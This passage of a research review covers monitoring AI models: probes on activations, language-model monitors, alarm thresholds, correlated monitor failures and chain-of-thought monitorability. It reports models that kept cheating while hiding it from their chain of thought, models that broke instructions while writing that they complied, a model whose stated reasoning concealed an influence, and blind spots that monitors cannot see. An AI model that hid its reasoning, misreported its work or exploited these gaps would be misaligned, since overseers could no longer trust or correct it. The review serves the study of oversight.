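Yu and colleagues tested this limit by having a model only read prompts. With a small set of observation points, DMI-Lib added 13% to 32%, well above the overhead in their main tests. With all 325 points switched on, including the attention patterns, it added 575% to 726%, so the job took about seven to eight times as long. PyTorch's hooks added even more, at 807%. A larger buffer only postponed the slowdown. A service that reads long documents and gives short answers might therefore have a higher overhead than the one measured in the main tests.

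An operator whose link is full can read activations at fewer points, accept the delay or stop recording some requests. In one overload test, leaving some requests unrecorded cut DMI-Lib's overhead from 692% to 56%. This may be fine for a researcher collecting a sample, but a safety monitor that skips requests when the server is busy could miss the ones it is meant to catch.

Khatri's software offers a similar choice. In a test with a deliberately slow probe, letting the probe skip activations kept the model at nearly full speed, but the probe processed only about half of them. Making the model wait for the probe preserved every activation and cut the model's speed by 53%.

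### Activations that change when read, or cannot be read

Reading activations can slightly change a model's output, even if the weights stay the same. A processor often combines several operations and keeps the intermediate results at high precision. Reading a result between two of these operations forces the processor to write it to memory first, usually in a less precise format, and the rounding can change later numbers.

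Yu and colleagues tested whether reading activations changes a model's output, using a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, running on vLLM. At most observation points, the output stayed identical to the last bit. It changed when they read the queries and keys (the vectors that determine which earlier tokens each token draws on) in the 16-bit format that models commonly use, but not in 32-bit format. There is no obvious reason for such small rounding differences to make predictions worse on average, but a monitored model may occasionally choose a different word from an unmonitored one.

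The attention patterns were not available in this setup because fast attention software computes them in small blocks and never stores the full table. To read them, an operator would have to rewrite that software or use a slower method.

### Monitoring without moving the activations

Much of the overhead comes from moving activations off the card, so a monitor that runs on the card can add much less overhead. In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) build monitors from sparse autoencoder features. Each monitor checks whether a few features are active and combines the results with a short logical rule, such as "feature A or feature B, but not feature C". It needs only the parts of the autoencoder that compute those features, and it stores yes-or-no values instead of full activations.

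One test ran 1,000 such monitors on the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2, covering all 42 layers and every token. The model kept 97% to 98% of its normal speed on vLLM. With the same number of small neural-network probes or full autoencoder probes, it kept only 66% to 81%. Some of the monitors were artificial, because the test measured speed and not detection accuracy. The test used a single A100 GPU, so the results do not show how much monitoring slows a model split across several.

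Reading a single layer's activations may add almost no delay. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports that capturing one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model caused no measurable delay with one request at a time and a 0.067% delay with eight. These figures exclude the time needed to run a probe on the activations.

Probes can add a larger share of delay when the model is fast. In Khatri's laptop tests, eight small neural-network probes took 1.28 milliseconds per token, only 2.7% of the about 47 milliseconds GPT-2 needed on the laptop's processor. Llama-3.1-8B took 7 milliseconds per token on Yu and colleagues' server, so the probes would add 18% if they took as long there. Khatri therefore makes no claim about overhead on graphics cards. An operator can avoid the delay by running the probes separately, but the model may then write more text before a probe raises an alarm.

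### Shared access through NDIF

The main obstacle for a university researcher may be getting a large model to run at all. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service funded by the US National Science Foundation, keeps large open models loaded on its computers. A researcher writes an experiment with the NNsight library, which turns the experiment into a list of operations, such as "read the output of layer 16" or "set these three neurons to 10". NDIF inserts the operations into a run of the model and returns only the results the researcher asked for. Several people can use the same copy of a model at once because the service prevents them from changing its weights.

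Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF, a remote service, with loading models on a researcher's own allocation of four H100 GPUs. Larger models took longer to load, while NDIF added a roughly constant communication delay, so NDIF was faster for models with at least 3 billion parameters. It was also much faster than Petals, another shared system, in experiments that alter activations, because Petals sends the activations to the user's computer and back, whereas NDIF alters them where the model runs.

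NDIF spares researchers the work and expense of running a model, but those savings don't show how much monitoring would slow a company's service. NNsight was one of the slowest tools in Yu and colleagues' tests. NDIF also cannot give outsiders access to closed models such as Claude, even if the companies could collect the activations with little overhead.

### What people learn from the readings

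Fast collection can produce more readings than anyone could examine. If Desai and colleagues' system converts all three sets of activations from the 70-billion-parameter model for a 1,500-token text, it produces 360,000 short lists of words, one for each combination of token, layer and activation type.

The lists may also omit what a reader most needs to know. In one of nostalgebraist's examples, GPT-2 is given a sentence that begins "Sometimes, when people say plasma", followed by another that breaks off after "when people say". The model correctly predicts "plasma", but the lens shows this only in the last few layers. Until then, the model must have kept some record of the word in a form the lens could not show. Nostalgebraist warned from the start that the lens reveals only part of what the model is doing, and in the *Pando* experiments the lens did not reliably help an auditor work out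 a model's rule.

Better lenses may miss less. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the Jacobian lens, which first multiplies a layer's activations by a matrix that estimates how a small change at that layer affects the last layer, averaged over 1,000 prompts. This corrects for changes in how successive layers represent information. The Jacobian lens gives meaningful words at earlier layers than the logit lens, but its readings from roughly the first third of the model are still mostly uninterpretable. In its basic form, it can name only concepts that fit into a single token.

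Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, tested whether people without a background in machine learning can learn from the logit lens. They built a website that runs the logit lens through NDIF and lets users copy activations from one prompt to another. In a study with 61 people, they compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, a popular teaching tool that shows how a transformer is built. A knowledge test afterwards was inconclusive about whether either tool taught people more. But 21 of the 32 people who used PatchLens tried prompts of their own, compared with 1 of the 29 who used Transformer Explainer.

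Before building the website, the researchers held a workshop on the logit lens for 13 philosophy graduate students. Of the ten who finished the exercise, nine found something potentially interesting. One student gave the model the pairs "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress" and then "pilot:". "Steward" ranked highly in several middle layers, but the model's final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". This might reflect a gender stereotype, but the student was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions". Another student ran so many versions of a prompt that there were too many graphs to look at.

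## What many monitors catch and miss

A person can check how a transparent model decides before anyone relies on it. Someone who reads a three-rule list for predicting rearrest can see that no rule mentions race, and this will hold for every future case. A monitor instead observes an opaque model in use and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. It may catch many of the same problems, but only as they happen and only if its builders knew roughly what to look for.

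### Training a probe and setting its threshold

Training a linear probe requires labelled examples. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, used 2,610 passages that experts had labelled by hand for content such as harassment and violence. They ran each passage through a version of GPT-4o, saved the activations, and fitted a logistic regression to 80% of the examples, keeping the rest for testing. For activations h, such a probe computes

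p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

and training picks the weights w and the constant b that minimise

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for a harmful passage and 0 for a harmless one. A harmful passage adds 0.11 to the sum if the probe gives it a probability of 90%, and 2.30 if the probe gives it 10%.

A monitor that follows an answer as the model writes it must score every token, but labels usually cover whole conversations. If every token took its conversation's label, the harmless opening of a harmful conversation would count as harmful. To avoid this, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, average their probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time and give the highest-scoring stretches most of the weight in training. Training then barely penalizes the probe for rating the opening as harmless, but heavily penalizes a confident false alarm in a harmless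 conversation.

The probe raises an alarm when p exceeds a threshold, which developers choose using a separate set of examples. For *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, researchers at Google DeepMind chose the threshold that gave the lowest weighted average of several error rates. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity.

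False alarms on ordinary traffic matter so much because attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it flags 90 harmful and 9,999 harmless ones, so more than 99% of its alarms are false.

Many papers report AUROC, the chance that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one, instead of choosing a threshold. This can be misleading. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, a probe monitoring AI agents had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of 38 positive cases at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms. This can happen if 8% of harmless cases score higher than every harmful one and the rest score lower. The AUROC is then 0.92, but a threshold that only 5% of harmless cases exceed is too high for any harmful case to reach. Thresholds meant to give 10%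 false alarms gave 18.7% to 20.0% on the test data. The sample was small and fell just short of the study's preset minimum of 40 positive cases.

### Probes against language-model monitors

The main alternative to a probe is a second language model that reads and judges the conversation. It needs an instruction rather than labelled examples, but uses much more computing power. Tillman and Mossing found that asking the model was a reasonable baseline, and that probes could do substantially better with enough training data.

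The Google DeepMind researchers compared how well both kinds of monitor detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The table's weighted error covers nine test sets, and the other columns show three of them.

| Monitor | Weighted error | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Short attack requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% |
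| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.71% | 0.7% | 25.5% | 11.4% |
| Simple linear probe | 6.18% | 1.1% | 11.4% | 13.7% |

The selected probe performed almost as well as the two larger language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Most of the probes had trained only on short prompts, and several designs became unreliable on prompts of up to a million tokens. One flagged 82% of the harmless ones, while the selected probe flagged 1.2%. Using the probe for clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash for uncertain ones did better still, with a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlap.

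A newer probe seems to have outperformed language-model monitors on the task it was trained for. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a probe with about 350,000 parameters on more than a million labelled segments of conversations with AI agents. Unlike a linear probe, it keeps a running memory of the conversation. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. On new sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful segments, while Kimi K3, a large language model, caught 72.7%.

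This test favoured the probe because its training labels came from the same procedure as the test labels, in which a language model worked through a series of questions about each segment. Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one attempt per segment. On outside data, language models raised fewer false alarms. The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%, although Kimi K3 judged whole sessions while the probe scored every token. On single requests about cybersecurity, the probe caught 78.7% of the harmful ones and flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 75.5% and flagged 2.9%.

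The probe needed little computing power. With 64 people using the server at once, it reduced the server's output by 4.8% when it shared the model's graphics processors and by 0.6% when it had its own processor.

Simple methods also did well at analysing the text that models write while they reason. In 2026, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues released nine tasks that test this kind of analysis in *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*. One task is to tell whether a model worked out an answer or copied a hint, and another is to predict whether a model will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. They compared GPT-5.2 as a monitor with three kinds of probe and a classifier that uses only word frequencies. On six of the nine tasks, the best of these simpler methods beat the best version of the GPT-5.2 monitor.

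For most tasks, the score was the share of positive cases caught multiplied by the share of negative cases cleared. Guessing scores 0.25, and always answering "yes" scores zero. GPT-5.2 did particularly badly at predicting when a model would stop, because it nearly always answered that the reasoning would end soon. The probes had an AUROC above 0.90 on this task even when trained on other subjects. But the test had only 58 examples, and Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge that a better prompt or another model might have done better.

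The word-frequency classifier was among the best methods, although it had no access to activations. The simpler methods may therefore have outperformed GPT-5.2 mainly because they trained on thousands of labelled examples, while GPT-5.2 was given a handful at most. The classifier is also transparent, since anyone can look up how much each word raises or lowers its score, so at least on these tasks, a transparent monitor could compete with an opaque one.

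### Probes in deployed systems

Google DeepMind now uses probes to detect misuse in publicly available versions of Gemini, and the research on Gemini probes informed their design. The error rates in the table come from test sets that include recorded traffic and many artificial prompts.

Anthropic has published figures from live traffic. Its researchers had already found that a linear probe could match a separate classifier 2% of the size of the model it protects, at almost no extra cost, as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, report. The later system, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, looks for requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and works in two stages:

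1. A linear probe scores every conversation from the activations of the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.
2. If the score exceeds a threshold, a classifier based on the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the conversation. A weighted average of the two scores decides whether to refuse.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calculate that a probe reading all the layers of the open model Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate language model, with 4 billion parameters, needs about 8 billion operations per token.

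In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of conversations to the second stage, and the system marked 0.05% for refusal. Anthropic puts the extra computing at about 1%, down from 23.7% for its first system of this kind. The new system used one-eighth as much computing as an earlier cascade of two language-model classifiers, but the share of traffic refused rose from 0.036% to 0.050%.

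The 0.05% includes any requests that the system was right to refuse, so it wrongly refused at most 500 in every million requests. It is harder to know how many harmful requests the system missed, because nobody labels all the traffic. Anthropic instead paid people to try to break the system. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one way to get detailed answers to most of the eight forbidden test questions, and none that worked for all eight.

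The choice of threshold is partly a policy decision. For its later model Fable 5, Anthropic widened the safety margin, knowing that the system would block more harmless requests.

### Combining several monitors

If one monitor misses 20% of problems, a developer could add four more. Suppose that all five miss 20% and falsely flag 1% of harmless cases, and that their errors are independent. The chance that all five miss the same problem is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%. The chance that at least one flags a harmless case is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. Other rules for combining them give very different results:

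| Rule | Problems missed | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 20% | 1% |
| Alarm if any of the five flags the case | 0.032% | 4.9% |
| Alarm if at least three flag it | 5.8% | 0.001% |
| Alarm only if all five flag it | 67% | practically none |

The figure of 0.032% holds only if the five monitors fail independently. If they always fail on the same cases, together they miss 20%, the same as one monitor alone. In an intermediate case, suppose that all five are unable to detect 10% of problems and err independently on the rest, with each still missing 20% overall. Together they miss just over 10%, and adding more monitors of the same kind hardly helps. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) found in tests on payments that monitors relying on the same source of information can all wrongly approve the same case when that source is false.

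False alarms also add up when one monitor checks the same job repeatedly. If an agent takes 50 steps to finish a job and the monitor falsely flags 1% of steps, independently, it will interrupt 39% of harmless jobs. Predicting how often users will be interrupted therefore requires knowing how many steps a job takes and how the errors are related, as well as the false-alarm rate per step.

Some evidence suggests that different kinds of monitor make different mistakes. *Activation Monitoring*, from 2024, reports that probes' errors were uncorrelated with those of classifiers that read text. On about 7,000 recorded attempts to get forbidden information from Claude, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that a probe's scores agreed less with a language-model classifier's than two such classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier worked better than combining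 the two classifiers, and used less compute. The researchers chose the weights for combining scores on the test data, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

In the same tests, probes that used more of the model's layers also missed fewer attempts, and a probe that used every layer missed about 1.4%. The layers all belong to one model, so adding layers is unlikely to reduce misses as quickly as adding independent monitors would.

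### Faults that one transcript cannot show

Some faults would go undetected by any number of monitors that all read the same transcript. Suppose a company's assistant tells a customer that the delivery address on file is 14 Elm Street. If the software has mixed up two customers' records, that may be someone else's address, but the transcript would look the same either way.

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, states the limit mathematically. Let P₀ be the distribution of transcripts when the system works properly and P₁ the distribution when it leaks another customer's data. Then for any monitor that reads one transcript,

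balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ · TV(P₀, P₁)

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of leaks that the monitor blocks and the share of clean transcripts that it approves. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₀ and P₁ give to the same set of transcripts. If leaked and correct addresses look alike, TV is 0 and no monitor can do better than random guessing. If every leak is obvious, TV is 1 and a perfect monitor is possible.

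Xu tested nine language models as monitors, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. When TV was 0, they were right about half the time, and by the theorem no model could do better than chance. When TV was 1, the leaked value was of the wrong type, such as a blood group given as an address. A 20-line program caught every such leak, but the models averaged only 60.9%. In a related test, telling them to check whether the value suited the field raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. Newer models might not need the hint.

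A second run can reveal influence that a single transcript doesn't show. The monitor changes the other customer's data and repeats the customer's request. If the answer changes, that data must have influenced it. The models were right 90.0% of the time when they had a second run and a rule for comparing the two answers, but only 50.4% of the time when they had to imagine the second run.

Repeating requests takes more computing, and someone has to decide what to compare. Language models often word the same answer differently, so not every difference means a leak. Comparing only the requested field caught 99.7% of leaks in that field but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the answer. Comparing the whole answer caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but flagged 75.7% of clean traffic.

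Reading activations may not help with this kind of fault. If the software gives the model the wrong customer's address, the model processes it just as it would the right one, so a probe has nothing to detect. The same limit affects some questions about the model itself, such as whether it behaves differently when it seems to be observed, because answering them requires comparing runs. With transparent software, an engineer could read the code and confirm that one customer's records never reach another's conversation in any run.

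### Agents that watch their teammates

In a team of agents, each agent can also monitor the others. *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (Kaminka and Tambe, 2000) proves when this is enough to detect every breakdown in teamwork without false alarms. Its main example is a team of three simulated helicopter pilots, two attackers and a scout. At a set point on the route, the attackers should land while the scout flies ahead. A breakdown occurs when the pilots follow different team plans, for instance because one did not notice that the team had reached that point.

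A pilot can't see its teammates' plans and has to infer them from how they fly, which often fits several plans. Kaminka and Tambe prove that if a single monitor always picks the interpretation in which the team agrees most, it never raises a false alarm but can miss breakdowns. If it picks the interpretation with the most disagreement, it catches every breakdown but raises false alarms. They also prove that no fixed rule based only on the amount of agreement can avoid both errors.

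Suppose both attack helicopters miss the landing point and fly on, while the scout notices it and goes ahead to look for the enemy. Each attacker sees the scout flying, which fits both the old plan and the new one, and concludes that nothing is wrong. The scout sees that both attackers are still flying when they should have landed. The team in this example can disagree about which plan to follow in six ways. An attacker that monitors alone and assumes as much agreement as possible misses two of them, both of which the scout catches.

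The general theorem is that if every agent monitors certain key teammates and assumes as much agreement as possible, at least one agent will detect any breakdown, and there will be no false alarms. This holds under three conditions:

- For any two team plans, some teammate must behave visibly differently under one than under the other.
- The true plan must always be among the interpretations that a monitoring agent considers.
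- All members must be carrying out the same team plan when things go well, with no sub-teams following plans of their own.

This is an advantage of monitoring from many points that the single monitors in the proof can't match. But the theorem covers only disagreement. If all three pilots miss the landing point, they still agree with each other, so nobody raises an alarm.

The theorem also assumes that the agents monitor one another, and teams of language-model agents may not. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient under $1,000, but meeting both targets was impossible. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among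 eight coding agents that shared files.

The teams' programs caught fewer cases of sepsis. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, but only 1 and 5 points with two older models. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so better models don't always make worse teams.

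To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues used another language model to review the agents' records. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix the problem when they did notice. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task. On the news task, they consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one of the five models.

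Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The best remedy was to make one coding agent responsible for overall safety, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety specification first. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to the single agent's level. All the agents ran on Claude models, so teams built on other models may behave differently. Still, every coding agent in the original teams could have run the finished program but had no reason to check it.

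### Alarms and reasons

An alarm can signal a problem but seldom reveals its cause. A linear probe reduces thousands of activations to one number, and a person can't tell from its weights what the model was doing. A language-model monitor can write out its reasons for objecting to a text, but those reasons don't explain how the monitored model came to write it.

Some monitors can show where the problem is. The probe that Alfano and colleagues trained scores every token, so a reviewer can see which request or command raised the alarm. They trained it with one label per segment. Similar probes trained with one label per session were better at recognising harmful sessions but worse at finding the harmful part.

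The simulated helicopter pilots could correctly detect a problem but misidentify its cause. In one simulation, the scout radioed the attackers to join it, but they never received the message and stayed where they were. The scout detected that the team had split up. But it guessed that headquarters had ordered the attackers to halt, because obeying that order looks the same as waiting for a message. If the scout acted on that guess, it might halt too instead of resending the message. Kaminka and Tambe report that the diagnosis failed whenever the monitoring agent had misjudged its teammates' plans, although the alarm was often still right.

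Gilpin's design in *System-wide Monitoring Architectures with Explanations* (2020) is meant to supply the reasons as well. It groups the subsystems of a machine, such as a self-driving car, into overlapping committees. Each subsystem has a monitor that checks its decisions against common-sense facts and rules, and it must be able to justify those decisions to its committees. For example, a monitor might reject the label "mailbox" for something crossing the road, because mailboxes don't move. When subsystems' decisions conflict, another program arranges their arguments in a tree, so that a person can trace what supports the final decision and ask what would have changed it.

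Gilpin used this method to find wrong labels in data from partly self-driving vehicles and to resolve conflicts in simulated driving scenes. The tree can explain why the car as a whole rejected the label, but not why the vision network mistook a pedestrian for a mailbox. Gilpin says such systems are hard to evaluate and proposes testing them on tasks that a person and a machine can complete together only with the help of explanations.

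## Training and design choices that keep a model monitorable

Adding a probe to a finished model leaves its predictions unchanged, but the probe works only if training has left the relevant information in the activations in a usable form. Similarly, a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning works only if the model keeps writing it. To keep these monitors working, a company may have to turn down a cheaper design or a training method that would improve performance, so monitoring could still leave it with a more expensive or less capable model.

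### Chain-of-thought reasoning

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers, intermediate text that works through the problem. For example, if asked for 17 × 24, it might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then answer 408. Each token becomes input for the tokens that follow. A standard language model has a fixed number of layers, so on a long problem it has to write down intermediate results to use them in later steps.

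Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, which makes the kinds of response that earn a high reward more likely. If the reward depends only on the result, training does not directly penalise signs of misbehaviour in the chain of thought. A model that cheats on a programming task may therefore write that it is going to cheat. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call monitoring the chain of thought for such signs a "fragile" opportunity for AI safety. Their group includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

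### Faithful text and useful text

A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately describes the computation behind the answer. OpenAI calls it monitorable if a monitor can use it to predict something about the model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheated. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of text that is monitorable without being completely faithful. A model doing long multiplication may leave out the step 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that knows this fact can still follow the rest.

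*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers often treat evidence for either faithfulness or monitorability as evidence for the other. In the paper's first study, the open model DeepSeek-14B looked for security flaws in code. Li, Ma and colleagues found a direction in the model's activations associated with written statements identifying a flaw, and removed it while the model worked. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random directions. This is some evidence that the written step reflects something the model uses, although the difference is only borderline significant.

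A jury of three language models then judged whether each analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and a reference answer, but was right in only 42% of cases, while calling every analysis correct would have scored 53%. In one case, DeepSeek-14B claimed that null characters inside text would make a program reserve too little memory. The jury accepted this, although the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character.

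In the second study, the prompt claimed that an expert endorsed a wrong answer, and a GPT-5.4 monitor had to tell whether the model had switched to it. The monitor was right in all 22 cases, but it had been given the correct answers, and a rule based only on the model's final answer did equally well. Seven attempts to locate the part of the network responsible for the switch failed, so the monitor's success does not show whether the written reasoning was faithful.

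Neither study clearly shows one property without the other, because the first doesn't fully establish that the reasoning was faithful and the second doesn't establish that it was unfaithful. They do show how little one kind of evidence reveals about the other. Li and colleagues propose that every claim about oversight list which links between the model, its text and the monitor the researchers tested, and which they assumed.

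### OpenAI's monitorability tax

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduces 13 evaluations. In some, researchers change the input, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor must tell whether the change affected the answer. In others, experts list the few possible ways to solve a problem, and the monitor must identify the steps the model took. The rest test whether the monitor can predict a measurable property of the output, such as cheating on a programming task. As in the tests by Ivanova and colleagues, the basic score is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears.

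In almost every setting, reading the chain of thought worked much better than reading only the model's actions and answers. Models that wrote longer chains of thought were also easier to monitor.

To test the effect of model size, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and programming. It ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model writes, and compared how easy it was to monitor models with equal scores on standard tests. In general, a small model that wrote a lot could match the scores of a large model that wrote little, and the small model was easier to monitor. One likely reason is that a large model does more computation per token, so it can do more of the work without writing it down.

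The small model needs more computation to reach the same score, and OpenAI calls this extra computation a monitorability tax. For illustration, suppose a model with 100 billion parameters solves a problem in 1,000 tokens and a model with 10 billion needs 30,000. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the small model uses about three times as much. OpenAI marks the multiples for some of its own models on a chart, but its announcement gives no overall figure.

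OpenAI also uses the term for a loss of capability. A company with computing to spare could let the large model reason for longer or switch to the small one, which would be slightly less capable but much easier to monitor. The tax can therefore appear as extra computing at runtime if the company holds performance fixed, or as lower performance if it holds computing fixed.

This evidence is limited because OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend. The standard tests covered the same subjects as the training, so the loss of ability might be larger in other subjects. A small model that writes much more may also make users wait longer.

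Asking the model about its answer afterwards improves monitorability with less computing, because only the answers that someone wants to check require extra computing. OpenAI tried questions such as whether the model had made meaningful use of a hint. These follow-up questions helped most when the model had originally written little. The model's new chain of thought was more informative to the monitor than its reply.

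### Shorter reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

In 2025, OpenAI found that two of its largest reinforcement learning runs had not made its models noticeably harder to monitor. Guan and colleagues later traced an apparent drop in monitorability late in training, seen on one test, to noise. The test had included questions on which a hint only appeared to change the model's answers, so the monitor had nothing to detect on those questions.

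OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the gap arises because Astra writes shorter chains of thought, some of them nearly empty. When OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, the gap largely closed on three tests but remained on two others. In one of those two, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers to health questions, but the chain of thought gave reasons that seemed independent of that opinion.

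Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task Astra can complete without a chain of thought may also have grown about tenfold. A model that needs less written reasoning is more capable and probably cheaper to run, but it gives a monitor less to read. Making Astra write more would restore some of its monitorability but require extra computing, which is another example of the monitorability tax.

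Monitors given only actions and answers did better on Astra than on Sol, partly because Astra's answers to some questions more often acknowledged what had influenced them. But monitors given everything generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

Astra is also better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. In March 2026, OpenAI had found that reasoning models struggled to do this even when told they were being monitored. Astra's ability grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI is still investigating why.

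### What training rewards

A developer can try to stop a model from cheating by penalising it whenever its chain of thought mentions cheating. OpenAI tried this in *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from March 2025. A little of this training produced more capable and better-behaved agents. With too much, the agents still cheated at a significant rate but no longer mentioned it in their chain of thought. The paper therefore uses "monitorability tax" in an earlier sense, to mean what a developer gives up by not putting strong pressure on the chain of thought.

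Leaving the chain of thought alone may not be enough to keep a model monitorable. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open models with rewards that contradicted their instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but training rewarded answers that exceeded it. In another, the prompt called for working code, but training rewarded only code that passed some tests and failed others.

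The models learned to do what the reward favoured in 87% of cases on average, while models trained with the correct reward did so in 5%. A monitor that read the chains of thought flagged only 18% of the cases in which a model broke its instructions. In the word-limit task, a model would write about staying within the limit and then produce an answer up to three times too long. Training had not penalised anything in the chains of thought. The models mostly reasoned about the request in the prompt, even though training had changed their answers.

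Yan and Hewitt also found a remedy that doesn't require knowing the fault in advance. They collected outputs that had earned different rewards during training and asked a language model to infer what the reward favoured. When they trained the models with this description in the prompt, the chains of thought began to mention it, and one model wrote that it needed to produce a "buggy solution". The models still learned to break their instructions, but monitorability scores rose by an average of 0.42 on one measure and 0.24 on another, on a scale from 0 to 1.

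These results differ from those of OpenAI's two large runs, and *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* notes that earlier research was also inconsistent. The results may differ because Yan and Hewitt deliberately made the reward conflict with the request, whereas developers try to keep such conflicts rare.

### Architecture and readable activations

Activations can also become harder to read. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) tested whether probes can detect a language model's mistakes better than the model's confidence, which is the highest probability it gives to any next token. Suppose a model makes two predictions with 90% confidence. The first is right, so its loss is 0.11. The second is wrong, and the model gave the actual token a probability of 1%, so its loss is 4.61. Confidence is the same in both cases, so a probe that can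 distinguish them must be using other information.

Carmichael isolates that information as follows:

1. Record the loss, the confidence and the overall size of the activations for each token.
2. Fit a linear formula that predicts the loss from confidence and activation size.
3. Train a linear probe to tell from the activations whether the actual loss is above or below this prediction.
4. Rank the tokens by probe score and by loss, remove the part of each ranking that confidence and activation size explain, and measure the correlation between what remains.

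For GPT-2, removing these effects lowered the correlation from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models, the correction removed 60.3% of the signal on average. A stricter check also removed whatever a small network could learn from GPT-2's last layer, which left about half of the remaining signal. Much of what a probe for mistakes detects is therefore available from the model's output. This may not apply to probes for harmful requests, which detect something else.

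The controlled evidence comes from Pythia, a family of models that share their training text and most of their training procedure but differ in size and shape.

| Model | Layers | Attention heads per layer | Signal beyond confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 16 | 0.105 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 8 | 0.246 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 16 | 0.106 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 32 | 0.208 |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 40 | 0.238 |

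Both models with 24 layers and 16 heads had almost lost the signal, as had another version of the 1.4B model trained on text without duplicates. The three other sizes scored between 0.240 and 0.382. Early in training, the 1B and 1.4B models had signals of about 0.3. Both signals later fell sharply, and only the 1B model's signal made a lasting recovery. More probes would not have solved the problem, because no layer of the finished 1.4B model had a strong signal.

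Carmichael's title goes further than this evidence. No other Pythia model has 24 layers or 16 heads, so the comparison can't show which of the two matters, or whether some other feature of these models does. The comparisons between model families are only observational, because the models differ in their training as well as their design. The signal was 0.286 in Llama 3.2 1B but 0.091 in the 3B version. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and heads but scored 0.313 and 0.093, so architecture alone doesn't determine whether the signal survives.

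Carmichael concludes that good prediction and readable activations need not conflict. The 1B and 1.4B models support this only weakly, because the 1B model, which had the readable activations, predicted text slightly worse, though it is also smaller. The 12B model is better evidence because it kept the readable signal and should predict better than either.

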